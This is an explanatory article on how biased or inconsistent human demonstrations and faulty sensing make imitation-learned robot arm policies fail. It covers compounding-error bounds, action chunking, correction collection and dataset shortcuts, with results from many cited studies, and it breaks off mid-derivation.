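# How biased demonstrations and faulty sensing cause learned robot policies to fail, and how to test for it

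## How a robot learns from demonstrations, and how its errors grow

Imitation learning programs a robot by example rather than with hand-written rules for each movement. A person performs the task dozens or hundreds of times, usually by steering the robot itself, and a learning algorithm fits a program to the recordings. That program, called the policy, turns what the robot senses at each moment into its next movement. Researchers trained a vehicle to steer this way in the late 1980s, and the method is now one of the main ways to teach robot arms to handle objects.

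A policy learned from demonstrations can fail because of faults in its examples or its sensors. The people who recorded the examples may have performed the task inconsistently, or always under the same lamp. A camera may freeze or shift after the recordings end. To understand how these faults cause wrong movements, it helps to know what the recordings contain, what training minimises, and what changes once the robot acts alone.

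### One task, from recording to use

To teach a robot arm to pick up a can and put it in a bin, a person records demonstrations by teleoperation, steering the arm with a hand controller, a headset or a second arm. Many times a second, software stores the observation (everything the policy will later receive at such a moment) together with the action (the command the person gave).

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, used a simulated version of this task with 200 human demonstrations. Each observation consists of 23 numbers: the can's position and orientation, the same two quantities relative to the hand, the hand's own position and orientation, and the positions of the two gripper fingers. Each action consists of seven numbers that command the hand and gripper. A real robot seldom receives the can's position directly. In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor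 Diffusion Policy Training*, Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues (2025) stored colour images from a camera on a rice-scooping robot's hand, together with the robot's pose, and used hand velocities as the actions. The robot's measurement of its own pose, joints and gripper is called proprioception.

Training then treats the recordings as an ordinary supervised-learning problem. Behaviour cloning, the standard method, looks for the policy π whose predicted actions lie closest to the recorded ones. With N recorded pairs of observation oᵢ and action aᵢ, a common form of the loss is the mean squared error:

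L(π) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Some policies output a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. Training these policies maximises the average of log π(aᵢ | oᵢ). *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) gives this form. If the distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width, maximising this average picks the same policy as minimising squared error.

Neither formula has a term for whether the can ends up in the bin. In both, a command error of a given size counts the same while the hand crosses empty space as when the fingers close, even though accuracy matters more when they close. The loss also scores each pair separately, using an observation that the demonstrator's movements produced.

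When the trained policy runs, no person controls the robot. At each control step, the sensors deliver an observation, the policy computes an action, and a low-level controller drives the motors towards it. This moves the arm and perhaps the can, which changes the next observation. A rollout is one attempt, from the start until success, failure or the time limit. Malili's can task runs at 20 steps a second, so a rollout of 300 steps lasts 15 seconds.

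Engineers call this arrangement closed loop because the policy's actions determine what it observes next. A test on stored recordings is open loop, since each observation comes from the file regardless of the policy's earlier outputs.

### Kinds of learner, and a common set of tasks

Robot learners differ mostly in how they represent the action. The simplest method is direct regression, in which a neural network outputs a single action for each observation and training minimises the squared error above. Its weakness is that it averages conflicting demonstrations. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the action with the lowest squared error points at the obstacle.

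Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), introduced in 2023, uses camera images and joint positions to predict a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. During training, an extra network compresses each recorded chunk into a few numbers that describe how the movement was performed, so the main network can account for variation between demonstrations. When the trained robot runs, these numbers are set to zero, and the robot can average overlapping predictions from successive chunks to smooth its motion.

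Diffusion Policy, also from 2023, starts with random numbers and refines them over several passes, using the observation in each pass, until they form a plausible chunk of actions. Different random starts can produce different complete movements, so it can represent both the left and the right path without blending them. The version Malili trained predicts 16 actions and executes 8 before taking a new observation. At 20 steps a second, the arm moves for 0.4 seconds on one reading of its sensors.

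Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are much larger. Developers usually start from a network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it on demonstrations of many tasks, often from several kinds of robot. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. For example, π0.5, which the company Physical Intelligence presented in 2025, produces action chunks by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. In the robot part of their training, VLAs still learn by imitating recorded actions.

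Researchers often compare such policies on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, published in 2023 with human demonstrations. It was designed to study how a robot carries knowledge from one task to the next, but much later work uses it as a general test of manipulation, commonly through four suites of ten tasks that vary the layout, the objects, the goal and the length of the task. A LIBERO score is the share of simulated rollouts that succeed, so it measures closed-loop performance.

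### Why a small error on the recordings can become a large one

Developers usually check a policy during training by measuring its error on demonstrations held back from the training data. Those demonstrations were recorded with a competent person in control. If the policy steers the hand slightly too far left, the next observation shows the hand further left than in any of the recordings. The policy then has to extrapolate, and it may well send the hand further off. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets is called distribution shift, and here the policy's own actions cause it.

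Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the upper bound on the extra cost from a learned policy's errors grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose the task lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability, averaged over the T steps, that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator in situations from the demonstrator's own runs. A test on held-back recordings estimates ε. The argument has four steps.

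1. While the policy has matched every action so far, it is in the same situation as the demonstrator would be, and it incurs the same cost.
2. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is at most the sum of the chances at each step up to t. That sum cannot exceed Tε.
3. After a mistake the robot may be in a situation that no recording covers. Assume the worst: a cost of 1 on every remaining step.
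4. The expected extra cost of any one step is therefore at most Tε, and over T steps it is at most T × Tε.

Writing J for the expected total cost of a rollout, this gives

J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

If T = 300 and ε = 0.0001, the policy agrees with the demonstrator 9,999 times in 10,000. In the situations the demonstrator encounters, it makes 300 × 0.0001 = 0.03 mistakes per run on average. The bound on the extra cost is 300² × 0.0001 = 9 steps, which is 300 times as large because one mistake may spoil all the later steps.

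The figure of nine is an average, and individual rollouts can differ widely from it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to an example in which the extra cost does grow as T²ε, so nobody can tighten the bound without further assumptions. In such a case, with the numbers above, 3 rollouts in 100 could go wrong at the first step and lose all 300 steps, while the other 97 are perfect. If the mistakes are instead spread evenly over the run, the same reasoning gives a bound of about 4.5 costly steps.

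The bound also stops being informative at a fairly low error rate. At ε = 0.01, which is still 99% agreement, T²ε is 900, three times the number of steps in the task. The bound therefore doesn't show whether that policy will succeed or fail.

Assuming the worst after every mistake is often too pessimistic. An arm that misses its line by a centimetre can usually still reach the can. Ross and colleagues account for this with a number u, the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T. With u = 5 in the example, the limit would be 0.15 steps. However, ε here is the error rate in situations that the policy brings about, which can't be measured from recordings of the demonstrator.

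### Continuous actions

The derivation counts each action as either right or wrong. This works when a policy chooses among a few discrete actions, but a robot's commands are real numbers, and a learned policy almost never reproduces a velocity exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give an example in which a learner approximates a well-behaved function to within about 1/n from n exact samples, yet its expected rate of exact mismatches is still 1. With ε = 1, the older bound gives no useful guarantee. For continuous actions, we instead have to measure how far the predicted action is from the right one, and then determine whether small errors stay small over time.

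It would be natural to expect that they do if the robot is stable. Stability here has an exact meaning. Run the system twice from slightly different starting points, or with slightly different commands; the effect of each difference on the later motion must shrink at least as fast as C·ρᵏ after k steps, for some fixed C and some ρ below 1. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even this is not enough. They construct tasks that are stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator is in control, and in which a learner can make its error e on the demonstrator's data small. Yet on at least one task in the family, the cost in use of any sufficiently simple policy is at least a constant times

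min(1.05ᵀ · e, cap)

The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and over two million for 300. The cap is lower for policies whose output can change more sharply from one state to the next.

The construction uses two robots that behave identically along every path in the demonstrations and differ only in a direction that the demonstrations never cover. The policy must still have some response in that direction, with strength a. For one setting of the construction, each step multiplies a stray movement by |1.5 + a| on one robot and by |a − 0.875| on the other. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes both factors about 1.19. At that rate, a one-millimetre error grows to more than five metres in 50 steps if nothing else intervenes. Sending no command would keep both robots stable, but it would not imitate the demonstrator.

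This is a worst-case theorem. It assumes that the learner has only the demonstrations and does not know how the robot responds to commands. A "simple" policy is smooth, uses only the current state, and adds no randomness that depends on the state. The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are among real pick-and-place jobs. A companion result shows that if the robot may be unstable when left alone, errors can grow exponentially whatever form the policy takes. Another shows that plain behaviour cloning avoids this exponential growth if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path and the demonstrator reliably steers back to it.

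Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on their constructed system. As training went on, ordinary behaviour cloning's error on held-out data fell while its performance in rollouts got worse, so choosing the version with the lowest validation error would have been a mistake. Random commands did better than every learned policy over long rollouts, a result peculiar to a system that settles down by itself. Diffusion Policy did better than plain regression, and executing chunks of four or eight actions helped further.

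### When chunks and noise keep errors small

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why chunks help in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They attribute exponential error growth to feedback, in which the robot strays, the policy reacts wrongly to the new position, and the reaction adds to the error. The policy does not react while a chunk runs. If the robot is stable without corrections from the policy, the deviation fades during the chunk, and a long enough chunk shrinks it more than the next reaction can enlarge it. The squared error of the whole trajectory is then at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations, however long the task.

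The guarantee requires that the robot is stable without the policy's feedback, that the policy's response does not jump between neighbouring states, and that each chunk matches what the policy would do on some model system that it stabilises. The necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with the stability constants, so short chunks can be enough. Many robot arms plausibly meet the stability condition, because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the hand to the position the policy commanded.

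In simulation, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a difficult tool-hanging task, using 100 demonstrations from an expert program and exact state information. Executing slightly longer chunks raised success sharply. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action did not help as much, so the benefit came from acting without new feedback. Chunking failed badly on a simulated running robot that had no underlying stabilising controller. Even on an arm, chunking delays corrections, so a can that slips early in a 0.4-second chunk keeps slipping until the next observation.

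For systems that are unstable when left alone, Zhang and colleagues change how the demonstrations are recorded. Software adds random disturbances to the demonstrator's commands as the robot executes them, and the demonstrator keeps correcting. The recording stores the demonstrator's commands without the disturbances. The policy therefore sees how to recover from small deviations, which an expert's clean runs rarely show. Zhang and colleagues prove that when half the runs are disturbed and half are clean, the squared trajectory error grows at most in proportion to T times the error on this mixed data.

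This result requires a demonstrator whose control stabilises the robot, and the robot's motion, the demonstrator and the policy must all be smooth. The disturbance must also stay below a limit that depends on that smoothness. Smoothness is harder to assume during contact, because the forces change abruptly when the fingers touch the can. In the running-robot simulation, storing the disturbed commands as if the expert had intended them ruined the policy, whereas storing the clean ones improved it. The experts in these tests were trained programs, and a person steering a shaking gripper near a glass may find the method harder to follow. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that uniform noise suits highly dexterous work.

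### Collecting corrections, and what they cost

A more direct approach is to let the policy control the robot and record what a person would have done where it goes wrong. Ross and colleagues proposed a method for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It trains a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and runs it. An expert then supplies the right action for every situation the policy reached, and DAgger adds these examples to the original data and retrains the policy on all of it. After several rounds, the data cover the situations that the policy's mistakes lead to.

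If the training loss also bounds the task's cost, the guarantee becomes that some policy in the sequence has a total cost of at most Tε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best single policy on all the situations gathered over the rounds. The proof assumes a strongly convex, bounded loss and unlimited data in each round, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to T. The expert must also label new data in every round. This is awkward on a robot arm, because the person has to state the correct command for a moment when someone or something else was steering, without feeling how the arm would respond.

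Takeover methods make the person's part more natural. In the rice-scooping study, Ingelhag and colleagues let a policy run while an operator stood by with a controller. When the robot was about to spill, the operator pressed a button, steered the robot back to a good state and let go. The system saved the correction and the observations just before it as a new demonstration. The researchers then gave each policy ten 45-second trials to move as much rice as possible.

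| Demonstrations in training | Recorded time | Rice moved, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary | 272.0 s | 4.0 ± 4.0 g |
| 40 ordinary | 574.3 s | 19.8 ± 12.9 g |
| 20 ordinary, 20 takeovers | 377.8 s | 35.4 ± 11.0 g |
| 60 ordinary | 869.0 s | 41.0 ± 13.5 g |
| 20 ordinary, 40 takeovers | 465.6 s | 49.2 ± 9.4 g |

With 40 demonstrations, the advantage of takeovers is clear, at nearly three standard errors if we treat the trials as independent. With 60, it is about one and a half standard errors, so ten trials leave real doubt about the final difference of 8.2 grams. Still, the takeover policy reached at least a similar level with 46% less recorded movement.

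However, the 465.6 seconds count only recorded movement, not the time the operator had to spend watching the robot while it was doing well. Liu and colleagues also require continuous monitoring in Sirius, a system in which a person watches a working robot and intervenes when needed. Its training gives extra weight to the interventions and less to the robot's actions immediately before them, on the reasoning that the person had just judged those actions to be heading for failure. They report success rates 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real hardware than earlier methods. Corrections also cover only the failures that occur during collection. If nobody moves the lamp while the operator watches, the operator never records how to recover when it has been moved.

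### The route of a fault

Flaws in the demonstrations affect the policy during training. If two people grasp the can in different ways, or if the can always stands beside the same red cup, the policy may learn the inconsistency or the coincidence along with the task, and that flaw is then present in every rollout. Sensing faults occur during use, when glare, a frozen image or a shifted position reading changes the observation and causes a previously working policy to compute a different action.

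In both cases the first wrong movement may be tiny, such as a hand five millimetres too far to the left. The hand returns to its path if the low-level controller damps the deviation or the recordings include recoveries from such positions. Otherwise, the next observation is a little further from anything in the recordings, which makes the next action a little worse, and the error grows until the gripper closes beside the can. A lasting sensor fault makes recovery harder because it also corrupts the observations the policy needs to correct itself.

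## Inconsistent demonstrators and what the policy copies from them

People rarely perform a task the same way twice. One operator grips a can from above and another from the side. A practised operator reaches straight for it, while a beginner misses and tries again. Many people hesitate before a difficult grasp. The control device also affects how they move, since a joystick, for example, makes straight lines easy. Behaviour cloning treats every recorded action as correct for its observation, so a policy can copy any of these behaviours.

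### Averaging two good paths

Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and the bin. Some demonstrators carry the can past it 10 cm to the left of the bottle's centre, and the others 10 cm to the right. Where the two paths divide, the observations look the same, so a policy that gives one answer per observation must choose a single sideways position a. Count left as negative. If a share p of the demonstrations go left, the average squared error is

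p(a + 10)² + (1 − p)(a − 10)²

This is smallest at a = 10(1 − 2p), the mean of the recorded positions. With p = 0.5, a is 0, the centre of the bottle. With p = 0.7, a is −4, so the hand aims 4 cm left of centre and still hits any bottle more than 8 cm wide. It is likely to hit a narrower bottle too, because the gripper and the can also take up space.

Every demonstrator in this example succeeded, and training minimized the squared error as intended. In the 50/50 case, the path through the bottle has an average squared error of 100 cm², while always passing on the left has an error of 200 cm², even though it would work every time. More demonstrations in the same proportions would not move the mean. Training on absolute error instead finds the median, which is the left path in the 70/30 case, but at 50/50 every position between the two paths has the same error.

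The policy averages conflicting actions only when they belong to the same observation, so the danger is at the point where the demonstrations diverge. Once the hand is clearly to the left of the bottle, all the recordings that resemble this view continue on the left, and so does their average.

### How a policy can hold several strategies

ACT can avoid blending at the fork because the few numbers that summarise each recorded chunk during training can encode whether the demonstrator went left or right. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in policies of this type. Training also pushes these numbers towards a standard random distribution, and if it pushes too hard, they lose the information about the strategy. The main network then faces the original averaging problem. After training, ACT replaces the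 numbers with zeros, which are also not guaranteed to represent a path clearly on one side of the bottle.

In Diffusion Policy, random starting numbers decide between left and right. Datres and colleagues show that if the output changes only gradually with these numbers, the policy cannot give much probability to many well-separated strategies. To cover them all, either the output must change abruptly between nearby sets of starting numbers, or some sets must lead to actions that nobody demonstrated. In the bottle example, those actions fall between left and right and cause collisions.

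Even a policy that represents both paths well can switch between them partway through a movement. *SEAM* (2026) describes how this happens. The policy predicts a chunk of H actions and executes the first K, so the remaining H − K overlap with the start of the next chunk. If it predicts 16 actions and executes 8, the other 8 overlap. Ideally, the next chunk would repeat them, but it is generated from new random numbers and may follow an incompatible strategy, even if the view has hardly changed. The hand would then move left for 0.4 seconds and turn right. If both paths remained possible given the view for three chunks, and each chunk's path were random with equal odds, all three would take the same path only one time in four. In practice, the first chunk will often move the hand far enough along one path that later chunks follow it.

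ACT averages overlapping predictions, which smooths out small disagreements between chunks, but averaging a left and a right prediction again points the robot at the bottle. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) lists two other remedies. Bidirectional decoding generates several candidate chunks and keeps one that continues the previous movement. Real-time chunking generates the new chunk subject to the actions the robot has already committed to. The problem also occurs in driving. In the experiments of *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a basic diffusion policy could represent conflicting left and right turns, but its behaviour could be inconsistent in city traffic when it had no route to follow.

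### The dispute over multiple strategies

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether diffusion and flow policies succeed because they can represent several strategies, as researchers had long held. It compared flow policies with plain regression policies on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both, whereas earlier comparisons had often given regression a weaker network. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, such as hanging a tool on a hook, and those demanded high precision. On Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round it either way, regression did about as well as flow.

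Pan and colleagues then looked for separate strategies inside the trained flow policies. They sampled many actions at moments chosen for their ambiguity, such as when the block lay on its axis of symmetry, and found a single cluster. They also had the robot execute the mean of 64 sampled actions. If a policy had learned both a left and a right path, averaging them would recreate the collision with the bottle. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T, from 99% to 97% on a kitchen task, and from 80% to 76% on tool hanging.

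Another test removed the human variation. The researchers ran a trained flow policy with its random numbers fixed at zero, recorded the results as new tool-hanging demonstrations, and trained both kinds of policy on them. Flow succeeded in 72% of attempts and regression in 64%, compared with 78% and 58% when trained on the human recordings. Since a gap remained, they conclude that variation between demonstrations does not fully explain flow's advantage. That follows, but the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so human inconsistency may explain much of flow's advantage on this task.

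Their explanation is that flow policies build an action in several steps, with added noise and a separate training target at each step. To test this, they built a two-step policy that has these features but is not trained to learn a distribution of actions. On LIBERO's suite of long tasks, it succeeded in 82.2% of attempts, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression trained on squared error.

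Pan and colleagues suggest that policies trained on varied human data may lack separate strategies because each observation contains many measurements. With a few hundred demonstrations, two conflicting actions seldom occur at nearly the same observation, because the can or the hand is always in a slightly different place. A network can then fit both actions by switching sharply between them. In the kitchen task, where demonstrators completed the subtasks in different orders, regression produced about as wide a range of orders as flow did. A policy that switches sharply avoids the averaged path, but a trivial detail may decide which way it goes, and a small error in the observation could reverse the choice.

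The later work of Datres and colleagues largely reconciles the two positions. They too find few real conflicts in the standard simulated benchmarks, where regression remains competitive. Representing several strategies did matter in a synthetic navigation task and on a physical robot, both set up to have more than one valid action. Pan and colleagues likewise accept that regression averages the actions when the data truly conflict. Standard benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how much averaging will harm a new task. The risk is probably greater in a work cell where every object starts in the same fixture than on a cluttered table, because the observations repeat more exactly.

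### Pauses and slow recordings

Hesitation creates a similar conflict over time. If an operator pauses for one second before closing the fingers, a recording at 20 steps a second will contain 20 nearly identical observations paired with the command "stay still", followed by one that looks the same but is paired with the command to move at speed v. The operator started moving because they made a decision or because time had passed, and the current observation contains neither.

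Squared-error training makes the policy output the average command, v/21, which is less than 5% of the intended speed. If that command is too weak to overcome friction, the next observation is the same, the policy outputs the same command, and the robot stays stuck. A policy that always takes the most common command also never moves again. A policy that samples from the recorded commands stays still with a probability of 20/21 at each step, so it waits about a second on average, but roughly one time in twenty it waits more than three seconds.

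Action chunks reduce this problem, and *Spatial Attention* (2026) lists the ability to reproduce pauses as one of their advantages. If the robot executes eight actions at a time, a recorded chunk that starts at any of the last eight of the 21 observations includes the restart. The chance of restarting is then 8 in 21 per decision instead of 1 in 21. With a five-second pause, it falls to 8 in 101.

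Practitioners try to keep pauses out of the data altogether. Fortier, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox*, recorded 1,993 demonstrations on a box with buttons, sliders, switches, wires and a knob, which a two-armed robot had to operate. To avoid "bias and unpredictable behavior" in the trained models, they gave their operators these rules:

- Keep moving, and stay still only while something else is in motion, such as a wire that is dropping.
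- Finish within 20 seconds, or within 45 seconds when inserting a wire.
- End the recording as soon as the task is complete, without returning to a neutral position.

Fortier and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on hesitant demonstrations, so the effect of pauses on performance is unknown. The rules are only evidence of what experienced developers guard against. Policies still got stuck in certain arm positions, so the team had operators record several hundred extra demonstrations that began from those positions. These were especially helpful for pulling wires and turning the knob.

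A policy also copies the general pace of its demonstrations. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) observed in *DemoSpeedup* that even people with more than 100 hours of practice could not teleoperate a robot as fluently as they used their own hands. They attribute this partly to a blocked view, the missing sense of touch and equipment delays. Simply running a trained policy's actions at double speed makes the robot move in ways the data never covered. On 11 simulated tasks, this cut ACT's average success from 77% to 69%.

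Guo and colleagues shortened the demonstrations before training. They trained a first policy and sampled many actions from it at each recorded moment. Where the samples varied widely, they assumed precision mattered less and sped up the recording more. ACT trained on the shortened demonstrations finished 2.1 times as fast and succeeded in 82% of attempts. They attribute the higher success to the policy making fewer decisions per task, which gives errors fewer chances to compound.

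### Operators of different skill

The best-known measurements of operator skill come from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which presented robomimic, a set of tasks and human recordings. Six people remotely controlled simulated arms, and each recorded 50 successful demonstrations per task. The researchers classed two operators as "better", two as "okay" and two as "worse". They then trained policies with plain behaviour cloning and with a version that uses a recurrent network to remember earlier observations.

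The table gives success rates for a task in which the arm must pick up a square nut and place it over a rod. The policies received exact object positions.

| Operators who supplied the demonstrations | Number | Plain behaviour cloning | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Worse | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Better and okay | 200 | 56.7% | 74.0% |
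| Better and worse | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Adding the worse operators' 100 demonstrations to the better operators' 100 lowered the success rate of plain behaviour cloning by 12 points but raised that of the version with memory by about 7. One plausible reason is that the last few moments of a run show which way of working it resembles, so a policy that remembers them has less need to blend the different ways. On the easier task of moving a can, training on the worse operators' demonstrations instead of the better operators' reduced plain behaviour cloning's success rate from 83.3% to 56.7%, but reduced that of the version with memory only from 99.3% to 92.0%.

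A larger dataset can also produce a worse policy if it comes from more people. Plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 78.7% of attempts at the nut task when trained on 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator, but in 52.7% when trained on 300 from all six operators.

These figures are the best scores reached at any point in training, averaged over three runs, so they overstate every method's performance. Each group also had only two people, so their skill can't be separated from their personal style. A poor result for the "worse" group could reflect an unusual way of gripping the nut as much as a lack of practice.

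### Consistent actions and varied situations

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, tried to define what makes one set of demonstrations better than another. They start from the distribution shift described earlier, and judge data by how closely the trained policy stays to the situations in the demonstrations. For a task of T steps, they prove that

shift ≤ (1/T) Σₜ (T − t) δₜ, for t from 0 to T − 1

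Here δₜ is the average mismatch between the policy's and the demonstrator's action choices in the situations the policy itself reaches at step t. The shift and the mismatch are both Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The factor T − t gives early mismatches the most weight. In a 300-step task, a mismatch at the first step counts 300 times as much as the same mismatch at the last.

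Belkhale and colleagues measure two properties of demonstration data, action consistency and state diversity. Action consistency means that the demonstrator acts in much the same way in similar situations. Formally, the entropy of the demonstrator's choice of action, averaged over the situations visited, should be low. Belkhale and colleagues estimate consistency by action variance. For each recorded action, they average the actions taken in all recorded states within a fixed distance of the state where it was taken, then square the difference between the recorded action and that average. State diversity is the range of situations that the demonstrations cover. They measure its opposite, state similarity, as the average share of recorded states that lie close to a given recorded state.

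Developers often try to maximise the diversity of demonstrations, since a policy trained on more situations should encounter fewer unfamiliar ones. Diversity can conflict with consistency in two ways. Spreading a fixed number of demonstrations over more situations leaves fewer examples of each. An operator with an unsteady hand also reaches more situations because the operator's actions are less predictable.

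To separate these effects, Belkhale and colleagues had a program demonstrate how to steer a point around an obstacle. In one set of demonstrations, they randomly disturbed the motion but left the program's commands clean. In the other, they added noise to the commands, choosing the amount so that both sets covered equally varied states. At the highest noise level, policies trained on 1,000 demonstrations with disturbed motion succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 86.7% for policies trained on the same number with noisy commands. With 10 demonstrations, the success rates were 100% and 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues' noise injection also disturbs the motion and stores the clean command.

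Disturbing the robot's motion to make demonstrations more varied also helps only up to a point. On the square-nut task, with 200 scripted demonstrations, success under moderate disturbance rose from 27% to 82% as the recordings became more varied, then fell to 48%. Belkhale and colleagues attribute the drop to data spread too thinly. In the point-steering task, noisy commands often harmed a Transformer as well, so they conclude that a more expressive network does not remove the problem.

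The robomimic recordings show how hard it is to measure consistency. On the nut task, the "worse" operators had an action variance of 0.061, the lowest of the four groups measured, yet the policy trained on their data succeeded in only 2% of attempts. These operators had grasped different parts of the nut instead of its handle. Action variance compares single commands between neighbouring states, so it does not reveal that a grasp will cause trouble a hundred steps later. The length of the demonstrations predicted success better here. As average length rose from 150 to 190, 250 and 350 steps across the groups, success fell from 58% to 36%, 12% and 2%, although the first group also had twice as many demonstrations as the others.

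### What the control device adds

Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, compared three ways to record demonstrations on a physical arm:

- In kinesthetic teaching, a person moves the passive arm by hand.
- With a virtual-reality controller, the robot's hand follows the person's hand.
- With a spacemouse, a desktop controller, the person sets the speed and direction of the robot's hand.

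One demonstrator, who had practised equally with each device, recorded 100 demonstrations per device for each of three tasks, switching devices after every ten. The researchers trained a separate diffusion policy on each set of 100 and tested it in 20 trials, half of them in conditions outside the training data.

Kinesthetic teaching produced the best policies for turning over a glass and, by a wide margin, for opening a drawer. Its recordings also had the lowest action variance on these tasks, while the two remote methods covered more varied states. For pressing the pump of a hand-sanitiser bottle, however, kinesthetic data produced worse policies than data from the other devices.

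The reason is the way actions are derived from kinesthetic recordings. While a person moves the arm, its motors receive no commands, so the recording holds only the positions of the robot's hand. The researchers then replay those positions as targets and store the resulting commands. This works well in free space but fails during contact, because the controller pushes only when its target lies beyond the hand's actual position, and the recorded positions contain no information about force. Li and colleagues added a correction based on the error in the first replay. The second replay pressed the pump, but the commands it produced for the policy to learn from were jerky.

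The best policies trained on a mix of kinesthetic and virtual-reality demonstrations beat those trained on a single device by 20% on average. On the glass task, though, 100 mixed demonstrations gave 75% success and 100 kinesthetic ones gave 70%, a difference of one trial out of the 20 run for each policy. One person recorded all the training demonstrations, and someone with years of virtual-reality experience might well reverse the ranking. Twelve other people tried the devices and needed less practice with kinesthetic teaching, but most would still choose a remote method for large-scale recording because moving the arm by hand is tiring.

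### What the operator sees

A consistent operator can produce demonstrations that look inconsistent if they react to something the camera doesn't record. For example, if the operator goes left whenever a colleague stands on the right, out of the camera's view, the recordings show left and right turns for no visible reason. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, with 18 novices and 4 experts who each made 100 attempts to place a mug in a box with a simulated five-fingered robot hand.

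The experts and six novices saw the hand's real shape on their screens. Another six novices saw only points at its fingertips and joints, all highlighted in colour. The other six saw the same points, but with only those on the thumb and index finger highlighted. The researchers randomly drew 100 demonstrations from each group's successful attempts and trained diffusion policies on them, repeating the draw five times. One type of policy received the robot's pose and a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera. The other received the positions of the hand points that some operators had seen, plus two points on the mug. The last two columns give the success rate within 20 seconds, rounded to whole percentages.

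| Operators and what they saw | Successful demonstrations | Point-cloud policy | Hand-point policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real hand | 320 of 600 | 48% | 56% |
| Novices, all points highlighted | 352 of 600 | 54% | 54% |
| Novices, thumb and index highlighted | 441 of 600 | 46% | 57% |
| Experts, real hand | 360 of 400 | 62% | 70% |

Novices who saw the thumb and index finger highlighted succeeded most often, but their demonstrations produced the weakest point-cloud policy in the table. When the policy received the hand points, the same demonstrations produced the strongest novice result, by one point. The hand-point policy scored 11 points higher than the point-cloud policy, and the improvement appeared in all five draws. For novices who saw every point highlighted, changing the policy's input made almost no difference.

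Policies trained on experts' demonstrations scored 8 to 16 points higher than those trained on novices', even though every policy learned from the same number of successful demonstrations. A successful demonstration is therefore not necessarily good training data. A novice may reach the box by a detour, which the policy then copies. The hand travelled about 2 metres per successful attempt when novices demonstrated the task, compared with 1.55 metres when experts did.

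The ranking of the three displays is much less certain. Only six novices used each one, and Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test the differences between displays for statistical significance. The two policies also differ in network design, and the hand-point policy located the mug with an idealised detector, so the table doesn't show which input is better in general. On a physical robot, the point-cloud policies succeeded in 5, 6, 7 and 6 of 10 trials, in the order of the table, and these results are too close to rank the policies.

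## Accidental regularities in the data that the policy mistakes for the task

Demonstrations can be biased as a set even if every operator works skilfully and consistently. Suppose a team records a robot putting a can in a bin with the camera to the left of the table, then records it putting a cup on a shelf with the camera on the right. The viewpoint now predicts the action as well as the instruction does, and nothing in the training loss favours the instruction. If someone asks for the cup while the camera is on the left, the robot may reach for the can.

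This viewpoint is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right action in the training data but has no bearing on the task. Teams rarely create shortcuts on purpose. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million robot recordings made by separate teams. In one dataset, people's activity happened to change the background as the recordings moved from task to task. In another, the scene and the task changed together. Most of the datasets contain fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occur in more than one dataset. A view of the room therefore often reveals which dataset a recording belongs to, which narrows the likely tasks to a short list.

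### How much the viewpoint reveals

Xing and colleagues divide everything that varies between recordings into task-relevant factors u, such as the object's position and the instruction, and irrelevant factors v, such as the viewpoint and background. A shortcut becomes available when u and v are not independent in the training data. They measure the dependence by normalised mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

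H is entropy, the uncertainty about a value, measured in bits. For example, eight equally likely positions have an entropy of 3 bits. I(u, v) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing v reduces the uncertainty about u. The normalised value is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

Now take two equally large datasets with no positions and no viewpoints in common, and assume that position and viewpoint are independent within each.

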